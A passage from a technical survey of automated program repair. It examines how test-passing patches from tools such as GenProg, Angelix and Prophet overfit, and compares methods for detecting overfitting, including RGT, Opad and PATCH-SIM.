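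In the rerun with a corrected harness, GenProg found no plausible patch for any of the 37 defects that had none before. This answers one possible objection to the comparison with Kali, which used a corrected harness. The objection is that GenProg's original searches stopped at the first patch the faulty harness accepted, and might have found something better if a sound harness had made them continue.

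### The case for the older tools

The same paper also describes a much more favorable result for ClearView, another tool that generates patches and checks them by running the program. ClearView watches a program during normal use and learns conditions that always hold, such as a variable never being negative. When it detects a crash or certain kinds of attack, it looks for a learned condition that the harmful input violated. It then patches the running program to enforce that condition and watches later runs to see whether the patch works. In an evaluation, a hostile team tried to exploit ten security vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and ClearView's patches blocked nine. At least four of the nine patches were correct, even though the aim was only to keep the browser running safely. The patched browser also correctly displayed 57 harmless web pages that the team had chosen and ClearView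 had not seen before.

Qi and colleagues attribute ClearView's success partly to the information it gets from normal runs, which a test suite doesn't contain. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't controlled. ClearView was built for a narrow class of security faults and tested on a different program, so its results can't show how it would have done on GenProg's 105 defects. Still, ClearView's success shows that not every tool that generates and validates patches does as poorly as the three older ones.

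The evidence against those tools comes from one benchmark of C programs. GenProg's developers chose the defects and tried to make the set large and unbiased, so the critics can't have picked cases to make GenProg look bad. The results may still not generalize. Qi and colleagues expect deletions to pass less often where the tests cover the faulty feature better. They also had to leave out PAR, another prominent tool, because they repeatedly asked its developers for the patches without success.

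GenProg's developers accepted part of the criticism. The benchmark has since grown to 185 defects under the name ManyBugs, described by Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*. Its download page, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, thanks Qi and colleagues, concedes that some of the test suites are inadequate for strong claims about correctness, and calls libtiff's "particularly weak". The page defends relying on tests written by each project's developers on the grounds that outsiders don't know exactly what those developers intended. It describes the stricter checks in Qi and colleagues' replacement harnesses as based on those researchers' own intuitions about what the programs should do. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) also published a two-page response, *Clarifications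 on the Construction and Use of the ManyBugs Benchmark*, which included results with other harnesses.

This defense is somewhat convincing for libtiff, where the weak checks came with the project, but much less so for PHP, where GenProg's harness recorded failed tests as passes. Even a non-specialist can see that a library for reading images shouldn't let an attacker run code through an image.

In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues argue that comparing patches with the developers' fix is probably too strict, and that deleting functionality is sometimes acceptable. One of their examples is a GenProg patch for openldap, a directory server that attackers could shut down with a malformed request. The patch removed a faulty loop that checked very large request tags. The server could then no longer handle tags above 127, but this had no practical effect because openldap defines only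 30 tags.

Their other example is a web server running a version of PHP with a security hole in str_replace, a function that replaces text within a string. GenProg's patch closed the hole but stopped the function from replacing single characters. Le Goues and colleagues replayed past traffic, including 12,000 PHP requests, and the share of PHP responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that such a patch may be worth deploying automatically when the vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available.

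That is a reasonable argument for an emergency measure, but it depends on what the server's users need. A website that does replace single characters would break. The replay also covers only ordinary requests. Ordinary inputs would not have revealed the harm in the libtiff case either, because harmless images still load after the overflow check is removed.

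## How often passing patches are wrong, and why

Qi and colleagues inspected patches by hand, but the programs they studied often had poor tests and a poor harness, so their counts don't show how often patches overfit when the tests are good. Smith and colleagues studied this using small homework programs with carefully prepared tests. They measured correctness by running held-out tests rather than judging each patch themselves.

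### Patches built on one suite and scored on another

Smith and colleagues used the IntroClass benchmark, in which every assignment has black-box tests written by the instructor and white-box tests generated by KLEE. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. For the main experiment, they used the 778 of the 998 faulty versions that passed some black-box tests and failed others.

They gave the black-box tests to GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (later renamed RSRepair), then ran the white-box tests on every accepted patch. To see whether coverage mattered, they repeated this with random samples of a quarter, a half and three quarters of each black-box suite, keeping the same ratio of passing to failing tests. With 778 programs, four suite sizes and 20 random seeds, each tool made 62,240 repair attempts.

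GenProg found a patch that passed its repair tests in 25.9 percent of attempts, and TrpAutoRepair did in 31.1 percent. GenProg found such a patch in at least one attempt for 59.9 percent of the programs, and TrpAutoRepair did for 57.1 percent.

The median patch from both GenProg and TrpAutoRepair passed 75 percent of the white-box tests. The mean was 68.7 percent for GenProg and 72.1 percent for TrpAutoRepair. Each white-box suite has six to ten tests, so a median patch fails about two of them. AE did worse. It patched 35.7 percent of the programs, and its median patch passed half of the held-out tests.

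These figures are shares of tests, not of patches. The median patch failed some held-out tests, so at least half of the patches overfitted, but the exact proportion can't be calculated from a median and a mean. The scores also don't measure how much harm the patches did, because a program may have failed the same white-box tests before the repair.

Smith and colleagues therefore also compared each program's white-box score before and after the patch. TrpAutoRepair did worse the better the original program was, and programs that had passed most of the repair tests tended to pass fewer white-box tests after the patch than before. This makes sense, since such programs have few faults to fix and a lot of working behavior to break. GenProg showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. On average it broke more than it fixed in programs that had passed less than 75 percent of the repair tests,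 and it made almost no difference to better ones. Only TrpAutoRepair's results therefore support the conclusion that repair makes good programs worse.

### What helped and what didn't

Patches built with better coverage, meaning larger samples of the black-box suite, passed more of the white-box tests. The trend was statistically significant for both tools (p < 0.001) but weak, like all the trends in the study, so coverage explains only a small part of the difference between patches.

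The origin of the tests mattered more. When Smith and colleagues built patches on the white-box tests and scored them on the black-box tests, instead of the reverse, the held-out scores fell sharply for both tools. They concluded that tests written from requirements guide repair better than generated tests.

The swap changes both the suite the tool works from and the suite that scores its patches, though. In the median example, the white-box tests miss three of the six orders that the black-box tests cover, which makes them less useful for guiding the tool and also easier for a finished patch to pass. The conclusion is probably right, but some of the gap may come from the change in scoring.

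Making patches smaller did not reduce overfitting. Earlier work had claimed that GenProg's removal of unnecessary edits would, because a short patch has less room for code that treats particular tests specially. Smith and colleagues compared the shortened patches with the original ones and found no significant difference in the tests they passed. TrpAutoRepair's patches also overfit, even though each contains only a single edit.

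Combining patches hardly helped either. When GenProg had found at least three patches for a program using different random seeds, Smith and colleagues built a program that runs all of them and returns the most common output. It scored no better than the individual patches, except with TrpAutoRepair patches built on white-box tests, where the gain was statistically significant but negligible in size. Taking the most common output corrects errors only when the patches make different ones, and patches that pass the same good tests are apparently too similar.

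The students who wrote these programs were also trying to pass tests, and they also overfitted, since their final versions often failed white-box tests. Smith and colleagues write in the abstract that the tools perform no worse than these novices, but in a figure caption that tool-made patches are worse than human-written ones on average. Their detailed analysis found no statistically significant difference. The students' median score was slightly higher than either tool's, but the text and another caption are inconsistent about whether GenProg's mean was above or below the students'. The students' results also varied more. These results fit a small difference in either direction, and the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the tools and students perform equally well.

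### Synthesis-based tools overfit too

GenProg and TrpAutoRepair both make random edits, which might be why their patches overfit. *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experiment on several synthesis-based tools, which derive new code from constraints instead.

They mainly studied Angelix, a successor to SemFix that can change more than one expression at a time. When several expressions satisfy its constraints, Angelix tends to choose the one closest to the original code. For example, if the faulty expression was x − y, and both y − x and x would fit, it would tend to choose y − x because that keeps the subtraction. They also tested SemFix itself, and Angelix with two general-purpose synthesizers, CVC4 and Enumerative, in place of its own.

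They used 225 IntroClass programs with failing black-box tests and 651 faults from Codeflaws, a collection of programs from online programming contests. Codeflaws also has two suites per program, one that contestants could use and one the organizers kept for judging. The table gives the number of patches that failed at least one held-out test, out of all the patches each tool found.

| Tool | IntroClass | Codeflaws |
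|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

(The 75 percent for Angelix is the share of patches that overfit. It has nothing to do with the 75 percent of tests that the median GenProg patch passed.)

Synthesis-based repair tools have the same problem as random search. A synthesizer guarantees that its expression satisfies the constraints, but the constraints come from the same incomplete tests. Le and colleagues also point out that these tools return the first patch that passes without looking at alternatives.

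They suggest that CVC4 and Enumerative did worse because both ignore the original expression. The Codeflaws results fit this explanation well, with 54 percent for Angelix's own synthesizer against 84 and 87 percent for the other two. But the researchers had picked Codeflaws faults that are fixed by changing an operator or by tightening or loosening a condition. The right code for such faults is bound to be close to the wrong code, so a preference for small changes should do especially well there. On IntroClass the gap was only five or six points.

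Some of Smith and colleagues' other findings carried over only in part. Le and colleagues saw no substantial drop in overfitting as the repair suite grew, and concluded that synthesis-based tools may be safer than search-based ones when tests are few. However, Angelix's overfitting rate did fall as tests were added. With a quarter, a half and three quarters of the IntroClass black-box tests, 84, 81 and 79 percent of its patches overfitted, and on Codeflaws the figures were 88, 82 and 79 percent. The other tools showed no steady trend on IntroClass. Even if synthesis-based tools are safer than search-based ones, a tool whose patches are wrong about four times in five when tests are few is not safe to use in that setting.

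Angelix's patches overfitted at similar rates with the generated white-box tests (73 percent) and the instructor's tests (75 percent). For CVC4 and Enumerative, the generated tests raised the rate above 90 percent.

Le and colleagues also changed how many tests the tools use to derive their constraints. Angelix normally starts with two tests and adds another when a candidate patch fails it. Using all the tests from the start lowered its overfitting rate on IntroClass from 75 to 70 percent but raised it on Codeflaws from 54 to 81 percent. The researchers attribute the Codeflaws result to its repair suites, which average about three tests, compared with 40 in the held-out suites. That could explain why Angelix found more wrong patches, but not why the number that passed the held-out tests fell from 37 to 24.

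### Wrong patches that pass outnumber correct ones

These experiments measure how often accepted patches are wrong. Looking at every patch a tool could have accepted helps explain why. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) does this for SPR and for Prophet, which searches the same space of patches as SPR but in a different order.

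They excluded the 36 deliberate functionality changes from the GenProg benchmark, which left 69 defects. For each defect, they built 16 versions of the search space. The versions differ in how many suspicious statements the tool may edit (from 100 to 2,000), whether it may write more complex conditions, and whether it may write more complex replacement values. They then ran both tools for up to 12 hours on every version where doing so made sense, and recorded every plausible patch the tools found, not just the first.

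For 45 of the 69 defects, no version of the search space contained a correct patch. For 15 of the remaining 24, no version contained more than one, and the most for any defect was four.

Plausible patches were much more common than correct ones. In its baseline configuration, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for nine defects in programs other than PHP, and seven of them (about 0.3 percent) were correct. For 13 PHP defects, it found 285 plausible patches, of which 18 (about 6 percent) were correct. Long and Rinard name deleting functionality, which is all that Kali does, as one prominent source of the incorrect patches.

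They attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the other programs have between 12 and 773. PHP differs from the other programs in more than its tests, so this comparison alone can't show that the test suite is the cause. But Smith and colleagues varied the tests while keeping the programs the same, and their results support the same explanation.

A richer search space led to fewer correct repairs, even though it let the tool construct more patches. The table compares Prophet's baseline search space with its largest, counting only defects for which the space contained a correct patch.

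| | Baseline | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Statements the tool may edit | 200 | 2,000 |
| Defects with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |
| A correct patch passed first | 15 | 6 |
| An incorrect patch passed first | 4 | 11 |
| No patch passed within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

The larger search space contained correct patches for five more defects, yet Prophet repaired nine fewer defects and SPR's repairs fell from 11 to seven. According to Long and Rinard, this happened because the tools had so many more candidates to test that they ran out of time, and because more wrong patches passed the tests before the tools reached a correct one.

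Wrong patches can keep a correct patch from coming first even when the search has enough time. Long and Rinard made a smaller change to Prophet's search space for the PHP defects, only allowing more complex conditions. The space still contained correct patches for 13 defects, but the number of plausible patches rose from 285 to 447, and the number of defects for which a correct patch came first fell from ten to seven. No run timed out, so more computing time would not have helped with those three.

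### The base-rate argument

The general argument has four premises:

1. Every correct patch passes the tests.
2. Some incorrect patches also pass them.
3. The tool can construct many more incorrect patches that pass than correct ones.
4. Nothing else steers the tool toward the correct ones, so its choice among plausible patches amounts to a random draw.

If C is the number of correct patches that pass and O is the number of overfitting patches, then the chance that the chosen patch is correct is

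P(correct) = C / (C + O)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one correct patch and 200 overfitting patches pass the tests. A patch picked at random from these has a 1 in 201 chance of being correct, or about 0.5 percent. Adding a test that the correct patch passes and that rejects 90 percent of the overfitting patches leaves 20 of them, which raises the chance to 1 in 21, or about 4.8 percent. The new test is very good by most standards, but the accepted patch still has about a 95 percent chance of being wrong.

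How far to trust a passing patch depends on how well the tests reject wrong patches and on how many wrong patches there were to begin with. The same reasoning applies to a medical test for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even though the test is accurate. For defects outside PHP, Prophet's baseline search space had about 46,000 patch templates per defect, and a template can produce several patches. If a test suite let through one wrong candidate in a thousand (another invented figure), 46 wrong patches would pass from 46,000 candidates.

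The premises are not equally secure. The first fails when a test accepts only one of several outputs that the requirement allows. The second holds for nearly any incomplete suite and a reasonably flexible tool. Long and Rinard's counts support the third, but only for one benchmark and one family of search spaces, and only for defects that have a correct patch to find. For most of the 69 defects, C was zero, so the chance of a correct patch was zero whatever the tests were. Adding tests in that situation can only leave the tool with no patch, as happened when Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with stronger suites.

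The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, since no tool draws from a list of all its plausible patches. But it is a fair approximation for a tool that samples edits at random and stops at the first one that passes the tests, which is close to what GenProg does. Long and Rinard argue that such a tool has very little chance of consistently finding correct patches unless the tests are very strong.

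The formula also applies to one defect at a time, and averages over many defects can mislead. If each of the nine defects outside PHP had the pooled rate of 0.3 percent, a developer who looked at ten random plausible patches for each would expect to find correct patches for about 0.25 defects in total. Long and Rinard calculated an expected number of 2.1 from their data. A few defects must therefore account for most of the wrong patches, while others have few enough that a patient reviewer has a reasonable chance of finding a correct one.

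### Better tests and better guesses

The formula gives two ways to improve the odds for a given search space. One is to reduce O with better tests. The experiments on coverage and the PHP results suggest that this works, but each additional test tends to help less than its rejection rate implies. If a second test also rejected 90 percent of the 20 remaining patches in the invented example, the chance would rise to one in three. But those 20 have already passed a test that rejected most of the others, and a second test of the same kind may reject none of them. Long and Rinard doubt that most projects will ever have comprehensive tests. They note that even with PHP's large test suite, wrong plausible patches outnumbered correct ones by a factor of ten to a hundred or more for several defects.

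The other way is to abandon the random draw. A tool can use a prior, an estimate of how likely each patch is to be correct before any test has run. If a tool gives each patch a weight and chooses in proportion to it, the formula becomes

P(correct) = (total weight of correct plausible patches) / (total weight of all plausible patches)

In the invented example, suppose the prior gives the one correct patch 50 times the weight of each of the 200 overfitting ones. The chance of choosing the correct patch is then 50/250, or 20 percent. Adding the extra test leaves only 20 overfitting patches, which raises the chance to 50/70, or 71 percent. A prior and a test each multiply the odds of choosing correctly, so a moderately good prior can make up for a missing test.

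Angelix uses a simple prior that favors small changes. SPR uses a hand-written prior and tries changes to conditions before other edits. Prophet, which Long and Rinard present in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, learns its prior from fixes that human programmers made in open-source projects, based on the idea that correct fixes have something in common even across unrelated programs.

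For each candidate patch, Prophet records a long list of yes-or-no features. Some describe the kind of edit and the kinds of statement around it. Others describe how the patch uses a variable compared with how the original code uses it, for example whether a variable in the new condition is also a parameter of the function. The features leave out names and other details specific to one program, so that lessons from one project can apply to another. The score of a patch is proportional to

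(1 − β)^r × exp(θ · φ)

Here r reflects the edited statement's rank in the list of suspicious statements, and β is a number between 0 and 1, so the first factor shrinks as the statement becomes less suspicious. φ is the list of features, each 0 or 1, and θ is the list of their weights. Training sets the weights to make the human fixes as probable as possible. Prophet then tests the candidates in order of their scores.

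One of the PHP defects shows how Prophet's prior helps. PHP issued an error message whenever a program looked up a position beyond the end of a string, even when the program was only checking whether that position existed. The correct patch puts a condition around the line that issues the message. A wrong patch makes the function return before that line, which also skips the lines that fill in the function's result. The wrong patch passed all 6,957 tests in the suite because the test that exposed the fault didn't check the result. Prophet's training data for this example contained no PHP fixes, but Prophet had learned from other projects that correct patches rarely insert a return just before an assignment. It therefore ranked the wrong patch lower and reached the correct one first.

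Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 of the 19 benchmark defects whose correct patch was in its search space, compared with 11 for SPR. When Long and Rinard removed the features that describe how a patch uses variables, Prophet's number fell to 10. Both versions of Prophet found correct patches for 18 of the 19 defects within 12 hours, so the features only affected which patches it found first.

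The learned prior has clear limits. It can't produce a patch that the search space lacks, which rules out the other 50 defects. It also favors fixes that look like past fixes, and a correct but unusual patch will rank low. And it could not keep up with the largest search space, where a correct patch came first for only six of 24 defects. (Language models trained on human code bring a prior of a broadly similar kind, though having them revise a patch until it passes the tests selects for overfitting again.)

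A prior also matters less when the tests are strong. Long and Rinard imagined a developer who looks through the first ten plausible patches for each defect and stops at a correct one. Outside PHP, the developer would find correct patches for five defects using Prophet's order, and for 2.1 on average using a random order of the same patches. For the PHP defects, whose tests are stronger, the figures are 11 and 10.4. This comparison probably understates the prior's effect, because Prophet's ranking had already determined which candidates the tool tested within the 12 hours.

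## Detecting overfitting by running the patched program

New inputs for a program are easy to generate. Randoop, a test generator for Java, strings together random method calls, and EvoSuite evolves its tests to reach as much of the code as possible. Neither tool can determine the right output for a new input. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and it is the main obstacle to checking patches automatically.

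Methods that detect overfitting by running the program differ mainly in what they use in place of the missing answer. Some take it from the developers' reference patch. Others look only for events that are wrong in any program, such as crashes, or compare the program's behavior before and after the patch. For very small programs, somebody can write out the whole requirement as a contract. (Another group of methods, including classifiers trained on labeled patches, examines the patch itself.)

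### Comparing with the developers' fix

DiffTGen, a tool that Xin and Reiss built in 2017, uses EvoSuite to search for an input on which the patched program and the developers' version produce different values. An oracle, usually a person, then decides whether the difference is an error. According to Wu and colleagues, DiffTGen found tests that exposed errors in 39 of 79 patches. The 79 patches needed checking but weren't known to be wrong. The other 40 may include correct patches as well as wrong ones that the search failed to expose, so these figures don't show what share of overfitting patches DiffTGen detects.

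Random testing with ground truth, or RGT, does without the judge and treats the developers' version as right. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, applied it to 638 patches that 14 repair tools had generated for Defects4J faults. It works in three steps:

1. EvoSuite and Randoop generate tests from the program with the developers' fix. Each test records what that program does and expects the same from any other version.
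2. Each test runs three times on the same program. A test that fails even once is unreliable, perhaps because it depends on the date, and drops out.
3. The remaining tests run on the program with the tool's patch. If any test fails, RGT labels the patch as overfitting.

Ye and colleagues ran both generators 30 times for each of 117 faults and kept almost 4.5 million tests. A test can fail because the program returns a different value, throws an unexpected exception, doesn't throw an expected one, or takes too long.

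The researchers who published the patches had labeled 381 of them as overfitting. RGT detected 274 of these (72 percent), and DiffTGen detected 143. (Ye and colleagues call this an improvement of 190 percent, but it is 92 percent, because 274 is 1.9 times 143.) Part of the difference may be that DiffTGen compares only output values, so it has nothing to compare when a patched program runs out of memory, as two did in the study. But Wu and colleagues point out that the two setups also differed in other ways, including that EvoSuite had 100 seconds for each search in RGT and only 60 in DiffTGen.

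RGT missed 107 of the patches labeled as overfitting. A test can't expose a patch in code it never runs, and the test generators reached little of the code in Closure, a JavaScript compiler whose methods need complicated data structures as inputs.

The other 257 patches had been labeled correct by the researchers who published them, so running RGT on them checked those labels. The 160 patches that matched the developers' fix apart from formatting and comments passed every test. Sixteen of the other 97 failed at least one test. Ye and colleagues examined all 16 and concluded that ten were mislabeled. They sent the failing tests to the researchers responsible, who agreed in all ten cases.

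Ye and colleagues also describe a patch for a charting library that three repair tools had produced independently. One team labeled it correct, another labeled it overfitting, and the third could not decide. A panel of outside developers then judged it overfitting. After exchanging emails with Ye and colleagues, the second and third teams agreed that it was correct.

The remaining six alarms were false. Three resulted from an optimization or imperfection in the developers' fix, and the other three from generated inputs that broke a precondition, so the program never had to handle them. Ye and colleagues put the false alarm rate at six in 257, or 2.3 percent. That total includes patches identical to the developers' fix, which have almost no chance of raising a false alarm once the unreliable tests are removed. Among the correct patches that differed from the fix, the rate was about six in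 87, or 7 percent.

RGT needs a reference patch, which exists only after somebody has fixed the fault. Researchers can therefore use it to evaluate repair tools or, more recently, coding agents, but it can't help a developer whose program is still broken.

### Checking for crashes and memory errors

No program should crash, use memory it has already released, or lose track of memory it has reserved. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) introduces Opad, a tool that checks only for such errors, so it needs neither a reference patch nor a person.

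Opad generates inputs by fuzzing. It makes random changes to the inputs of existing tests and keeps the changed inputs that reach new parts of the program. It then runs each test on the faulty program and on the patched one, while a checker called Valgrind counts memory errors and lost memory. Let B be the set of tests that the faulty program passes and F the set that the patched program fails. Opad computes

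overfitness = |B ∩ F|

which is the number of tests that passed before the patch and fail after it, and rejects the patch if this number is above zero. For memory errors, a test counts if the patched program has more errors, or loses more memory, than the faulty program did.

Opad has to compare the patched program with the faulty one because large programs contain other faults that the patch isn't meant to fix. For 53 percent of the defects that Yang and colleagues studied, some tests failed both before and after a correct patch. Opad would have rejected those correct patches if it had rejected every patch with a failing test. However, the comparison also makes Opad miss some incomplete fixes. If a patch stops a crash on the tested input but not on others, the faulty program crashes on those other inputs too, so Opad doesn't count those crashes against the patch.

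Yang and colleagues tried Opad on 45 defects from the GenProg C benchmark. It rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75 percent) from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR. However, 248 of the 321 were patches for a single libtiff defect, and SPR had produced 238 of those. On the other defects, Opad rejected 73 of 179 overfitting patches (41 percent).

Opad also rejected the correct patch for the same libtiff defect. The faulty program had always stopped before it reached an outdated check further on. The correct patch let the program continue to that check, which then aborted it. The check was a real fault in libtiff, though not in the patch, and the developers fixed it after Yang and colleagues reported it.

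Yang and colleagues also connected Opad to SPR, so that SPR kept searching whenever Opad rejected a patch. This helped with another libtiff defect, in which a condition tested for more than one strip of image data instead of more than two. SPR first found patches that made the condition always false, which disabled the code for handling malformed images. Fuzzing produced such images, and the patched program crashed on them. After Opad had rejected 13 of these patches, SPR found the correct one.

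Yang and colleagues report that SPR's correct repairs rose from 11 to 12 as a result, but their results for individual defects show this increase only when Opad checks for crashes alone. With the memory checks on as well, Opad also rejected the correct patches for two PHP defects that SPR had previously repaired. The full version of Opad therefore removed many wrong patches but reduced the number of correct repairs from 11 to 10.

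Opad is also of little use for languages that prevent most memory errors by design. When Xiong and colleagues adapted it to Java and treated any new exception as a crash, it rejected none of 110 incorrect patches. With up to 50 generated tests per patch instead of 20, it rejected three.

### Comparing runs before and after the patch

Xiong and colleagues use more of the information in a run than whether it crashed. Their method rests on two assumptions:

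- PATCH-SIM is the assumption that a correct patch changes little about the runs of passing tests and much about the runs of failing ones.
- TEST-SIM is the assumption that two tests with similar runs have the same result, so that either both pass or both fail.

The whole method usually goes by the name PATCH-SIM. It describes a run as the sequence of statements that the program executed. The distance between two runs a and b is

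distance(a, b) = 1 − |LCS(a, b)| / max(|a|, |b|)

Here |a| is the number of statements in a, and LCS(a, b) is the longest sequence that can be obtained from both runs by deleting statements. Identical runs have a distance of 0, and runs with no statement in common have a distance of 1. The method then works as follows:

1. Randoop generates inputs for the faulty program, and the tool keeps up to 20 that reach the patched method.
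2. The tool compares each new run with the runs of the original tests and gives the new input the result of the nearest one, passing or failing. It discards ties.
3. It runs every test, old and new, on the faulty program and on the patched one, and computes the distance between the two runs.
4. It takes the largest distance among the passing tests, A_p, and the average distance among the failing tests, A_f. It rejects the patch if A_p is at least 0.25 or if A_p is at least as large as A_f.

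The tool handles only Java, but the median program is short enough to work through by hand. Each "if" and each "return" counts as one statement, and the faulty program's three conditions are labeled if1, if2 and if3. On the failing test med(2, 0, 1), the program runs all three conditions and ends without returning an answer.

Suppose the generator produces the input (6, 2, 8). The faulty program runs if1 and returns a, as it does in the passing test med(0, 0, 0), so the tool labels the new input as passing. The label is right, although the method never computes the median, which is 6. The table shows the results for three of the patches discussed earlier.

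| Patch | Run on (6, 2, 8) | Distance | Run on (2, 0, 1) | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (faulty program) | if1, return a | | if1, if2, if3 | | |
| New check (causes regressions) | if1, new if, return c | 0.67 | if1, new if, return c | 0.67 | rejected |
| "else" (correct) | if1, return a | 0 | if1, if2, if3, return c | 0.25 | kept |
| "return 1" (incomplete fix) | if1, return a | 0 | if1, if2, if3, return 1 | 0.25 | kept |

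The patch with the new check changes the run on (6, 2, 8), which passed before, so the method rejects the patch. Without the generated input, the largest distance on a passing test would be 0.25. That is just enough to reject the patch, but only because these runs are so short that one extra check makes up a quarter of a run.

PATCH-SIM can't distinguish the correct patch from "return 1". The two versions execute corresponding statements in the same order on every possible input, so the distances it measures are the same for both. It requires the failing runs to change, but it has no information about what the correct behavior is.

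Xiong and colleagues tested the method on 139 patches for Defects4J faults. It rejected 62 of the 110 incorrect ones and kept all 29 correct ones. With only the original tests and no generated inputs, it still rejected 54 incorrect patches. jKali's chart patch shows how the original tests can expose an incorrect patch, because it removes the whole drawing method from the run of a passing test.

The results supported the assumption about passing tests better than the one about failing tests. On passing tests, the average distance was 0.02 for correct patches and 0.25 for incorrect ones. On failing tests, it was 0.19 for correct patches and 0.33 for incorrect ones, so the incorrect patches changed the failing runs more than the correct ones did.

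The method can reject correct patches, even though it kept all 29 of the tools' correct ones. Xiong and colleagues also ran it on 194 fixes by the developers, and it rejected 16 of them (8 percent). Six of these substantially changed what the program did in passing tests. The other ten left the behavior almost the same but executed different statements, for instance by calling another function that does the same job. If the method also wrongly rejected 8 percent of the tools' correct patches, it would still keep all 29 about one time in 12. Xiong and colleagues note that the developers' fixes are more complex than the tools' patches. Wrong rejections may therefore become more common as tools produce more complex fixes.

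The method missed 48 incorrect patches. For 27 of them, the generated tests either did not reach the patched method or did not expose the wrong behavior. For 21, including some of those 27, the only test that reached the patched method was a failing one, so the tool had no passing run to compare.

### Adding tests during the search

Opad and PATCH-SIM examine existing patches. Yu and colleagues' UnsatGuided uses generated tests earlier, as additional constraints when Nopol builds its patch. No reference patch is available at that stage, so the tests' expected outputs come from the faulty program.

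In the correct domain, such tests are useful. One copied from the faulty median program would have 6 as the expected output for (6, 2, 8), which rules out the patch with the new check. In the buggy domain, they require the patched program to keep the fault. A tool can drop those that contradict the original failing test, since no patch can satisfy both, but the rest look the same as useful tests.

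Wu and colleagues report that UnsatGuided reduced regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases. But it made incomplete fixes better in two cases and worse in two.

Adding tests can reduce the number of correct repairs, even when their expected outputs are right. *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* describes an experiment on IntroClass, whose six assignments are simple enough to express completely as contracts. Each repair tool first ran with the instructor's tests, then with about 100 or about 1,000 additional tests. The added tests covered every input within a small range, and a reference program supplied their expected outputs. For the assignment named "median", the smaller set used all combinations of three integers from −2 to 2, and the larger set used those from −5 to 4.

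To judge the resulting patches, the experimenters translated them into C#, attached the contract for the assignment and ran Pex, a tool that searches a program's execution paths for an input that violates the contract. Each entry in the table is the number of patches that satisfied the contract out of all those the repair tool accepted, totaled across the assignments.

| Tool | Instructor's tests only | About 100 tests added | About 1,000 tests added |
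|---|---|---|---|
| Nopol | 6 of 29 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| GenProg | 18 of 281 | none accepted | none accepted |
| Angelix | 17 of 81 | 23 of 28 | 1 of 2 |

Most patches accepted using only the instructor's tests were wrong. Only 6 percent of GenProg's patches satisfied the contract, although in Smith and colleagues' experiment its patches had passed about two thirds of the held-out tests on average.

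Each tool had one hour per program. The larger suites worked very well for Nopol, which lost 21 of its 23 wrong patches and none of its correct ones. They were useless for GenProg, which ran out of time on all 1,143 programs with 100 extra tests. Angelix ran out of time on 122 of 232 programs with the largest suite, and its number of correct patches fell to one.

The study concludes that more tests don't lead to more correct fixes, but its figures include an exception. With about 100 extra tests, Angelix's correct patches rose from 17 to 23. The gain came from the assignment to find the smallest of four numbers. With the instructor's tests, Angelix produced 31 patches for it, all wrong, and with the larger suite it produced nine, all correct. The study's text lists 41 correct Angelix patches out of 111, but those totals combine all three suites. So better tests can lead a synthesis tool to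 correct patches, if the tool has enough time to process them.

Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish between adding tests to filter finished patches and adding them during the search, where they also affect which patches the tool builds and how many it has time to try.

### Why tests can't confirm a patch

Two of the patches Nopol produced with the largest suite were for an assignment to print the digits of a number. They passed a test for every integer from −512 to 511, but Pex still found inputs on which they violated the contract. Pex can show that a patch is wrong but can't show that one is right, because it explores only a limited part of a program's behavior. "Correct" in the table therefore means only that Pex found no violation. RGT and Opad have the same limitation.

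This affects individual patches and also comparisons between repair techniques. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) gives an example with four faults and two rules, A and B. For each fault, each rule picks one patch from the same set of candidates.

| Fault | A's choice | B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a correct patch | a wrong patch |
| 2 | the same patch as B | the same patch as A |
| 3 | patch a, unknown | a wrong patch |
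| 4 | a wrong patch | patch b, unknown |

Patches a and b passed all available tests, but nobody has reviewed them. Let a be 1 if patch a is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define b in the same way. The second fault can't separate the two rules, because they picked the same patch. A's success rate minus B's is then

(1 + a − b) / 4

This can be anything from 0 percentage points (if only b is correct) to 50 (if only a is correct), so A may be better or the two may tie. If a new test shows that b is wrong, the range narrows to between 25 and 50 points, and A is better whether or not a is correct. If a new test shows that a is wrong, the range is 0 to 25 points, and a tie is still possible. So only a test of b can settle whether A is better.

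Without the first fault, the difference becomes (a − b) / 3, and tests can't show whether A or B is better. They can show that a is wrong, that b is wrong, or both, but a tie remains possible in each case. To show that A is better, someone would have to establish that patch a is correct, for instance by reviewing it, and that b is wrong.

Nafis proves that the same holds in general. Each patch gets a weight that is positive if A picks it more often than B does and negative if B picks it more often. A's success rate minus B's is the sum of the weights of the correct patches. This difference is lowest if all the unknown patches with negative weights are correct and all those with positive weights are wrong, and highest in the opposite case. A test therefore raises the lowest possible difference when it refutes a patch with a negative weight, and lowers the highest when it refutes one with a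 positive weight.

Both ends of the range therefore move toward what the difference would be if every patch of unknown correctness were wrong. Tests can't change that figure, because it depends only on the patches already known to be correct. If it is zero, the range always includes zero, so testing can never show which rule is better. Nafis calls this the refutation limit. It often applies when both rules pick the patch that matches the developers' fix whenever there is one, since the known correct patches then favor neither rule.

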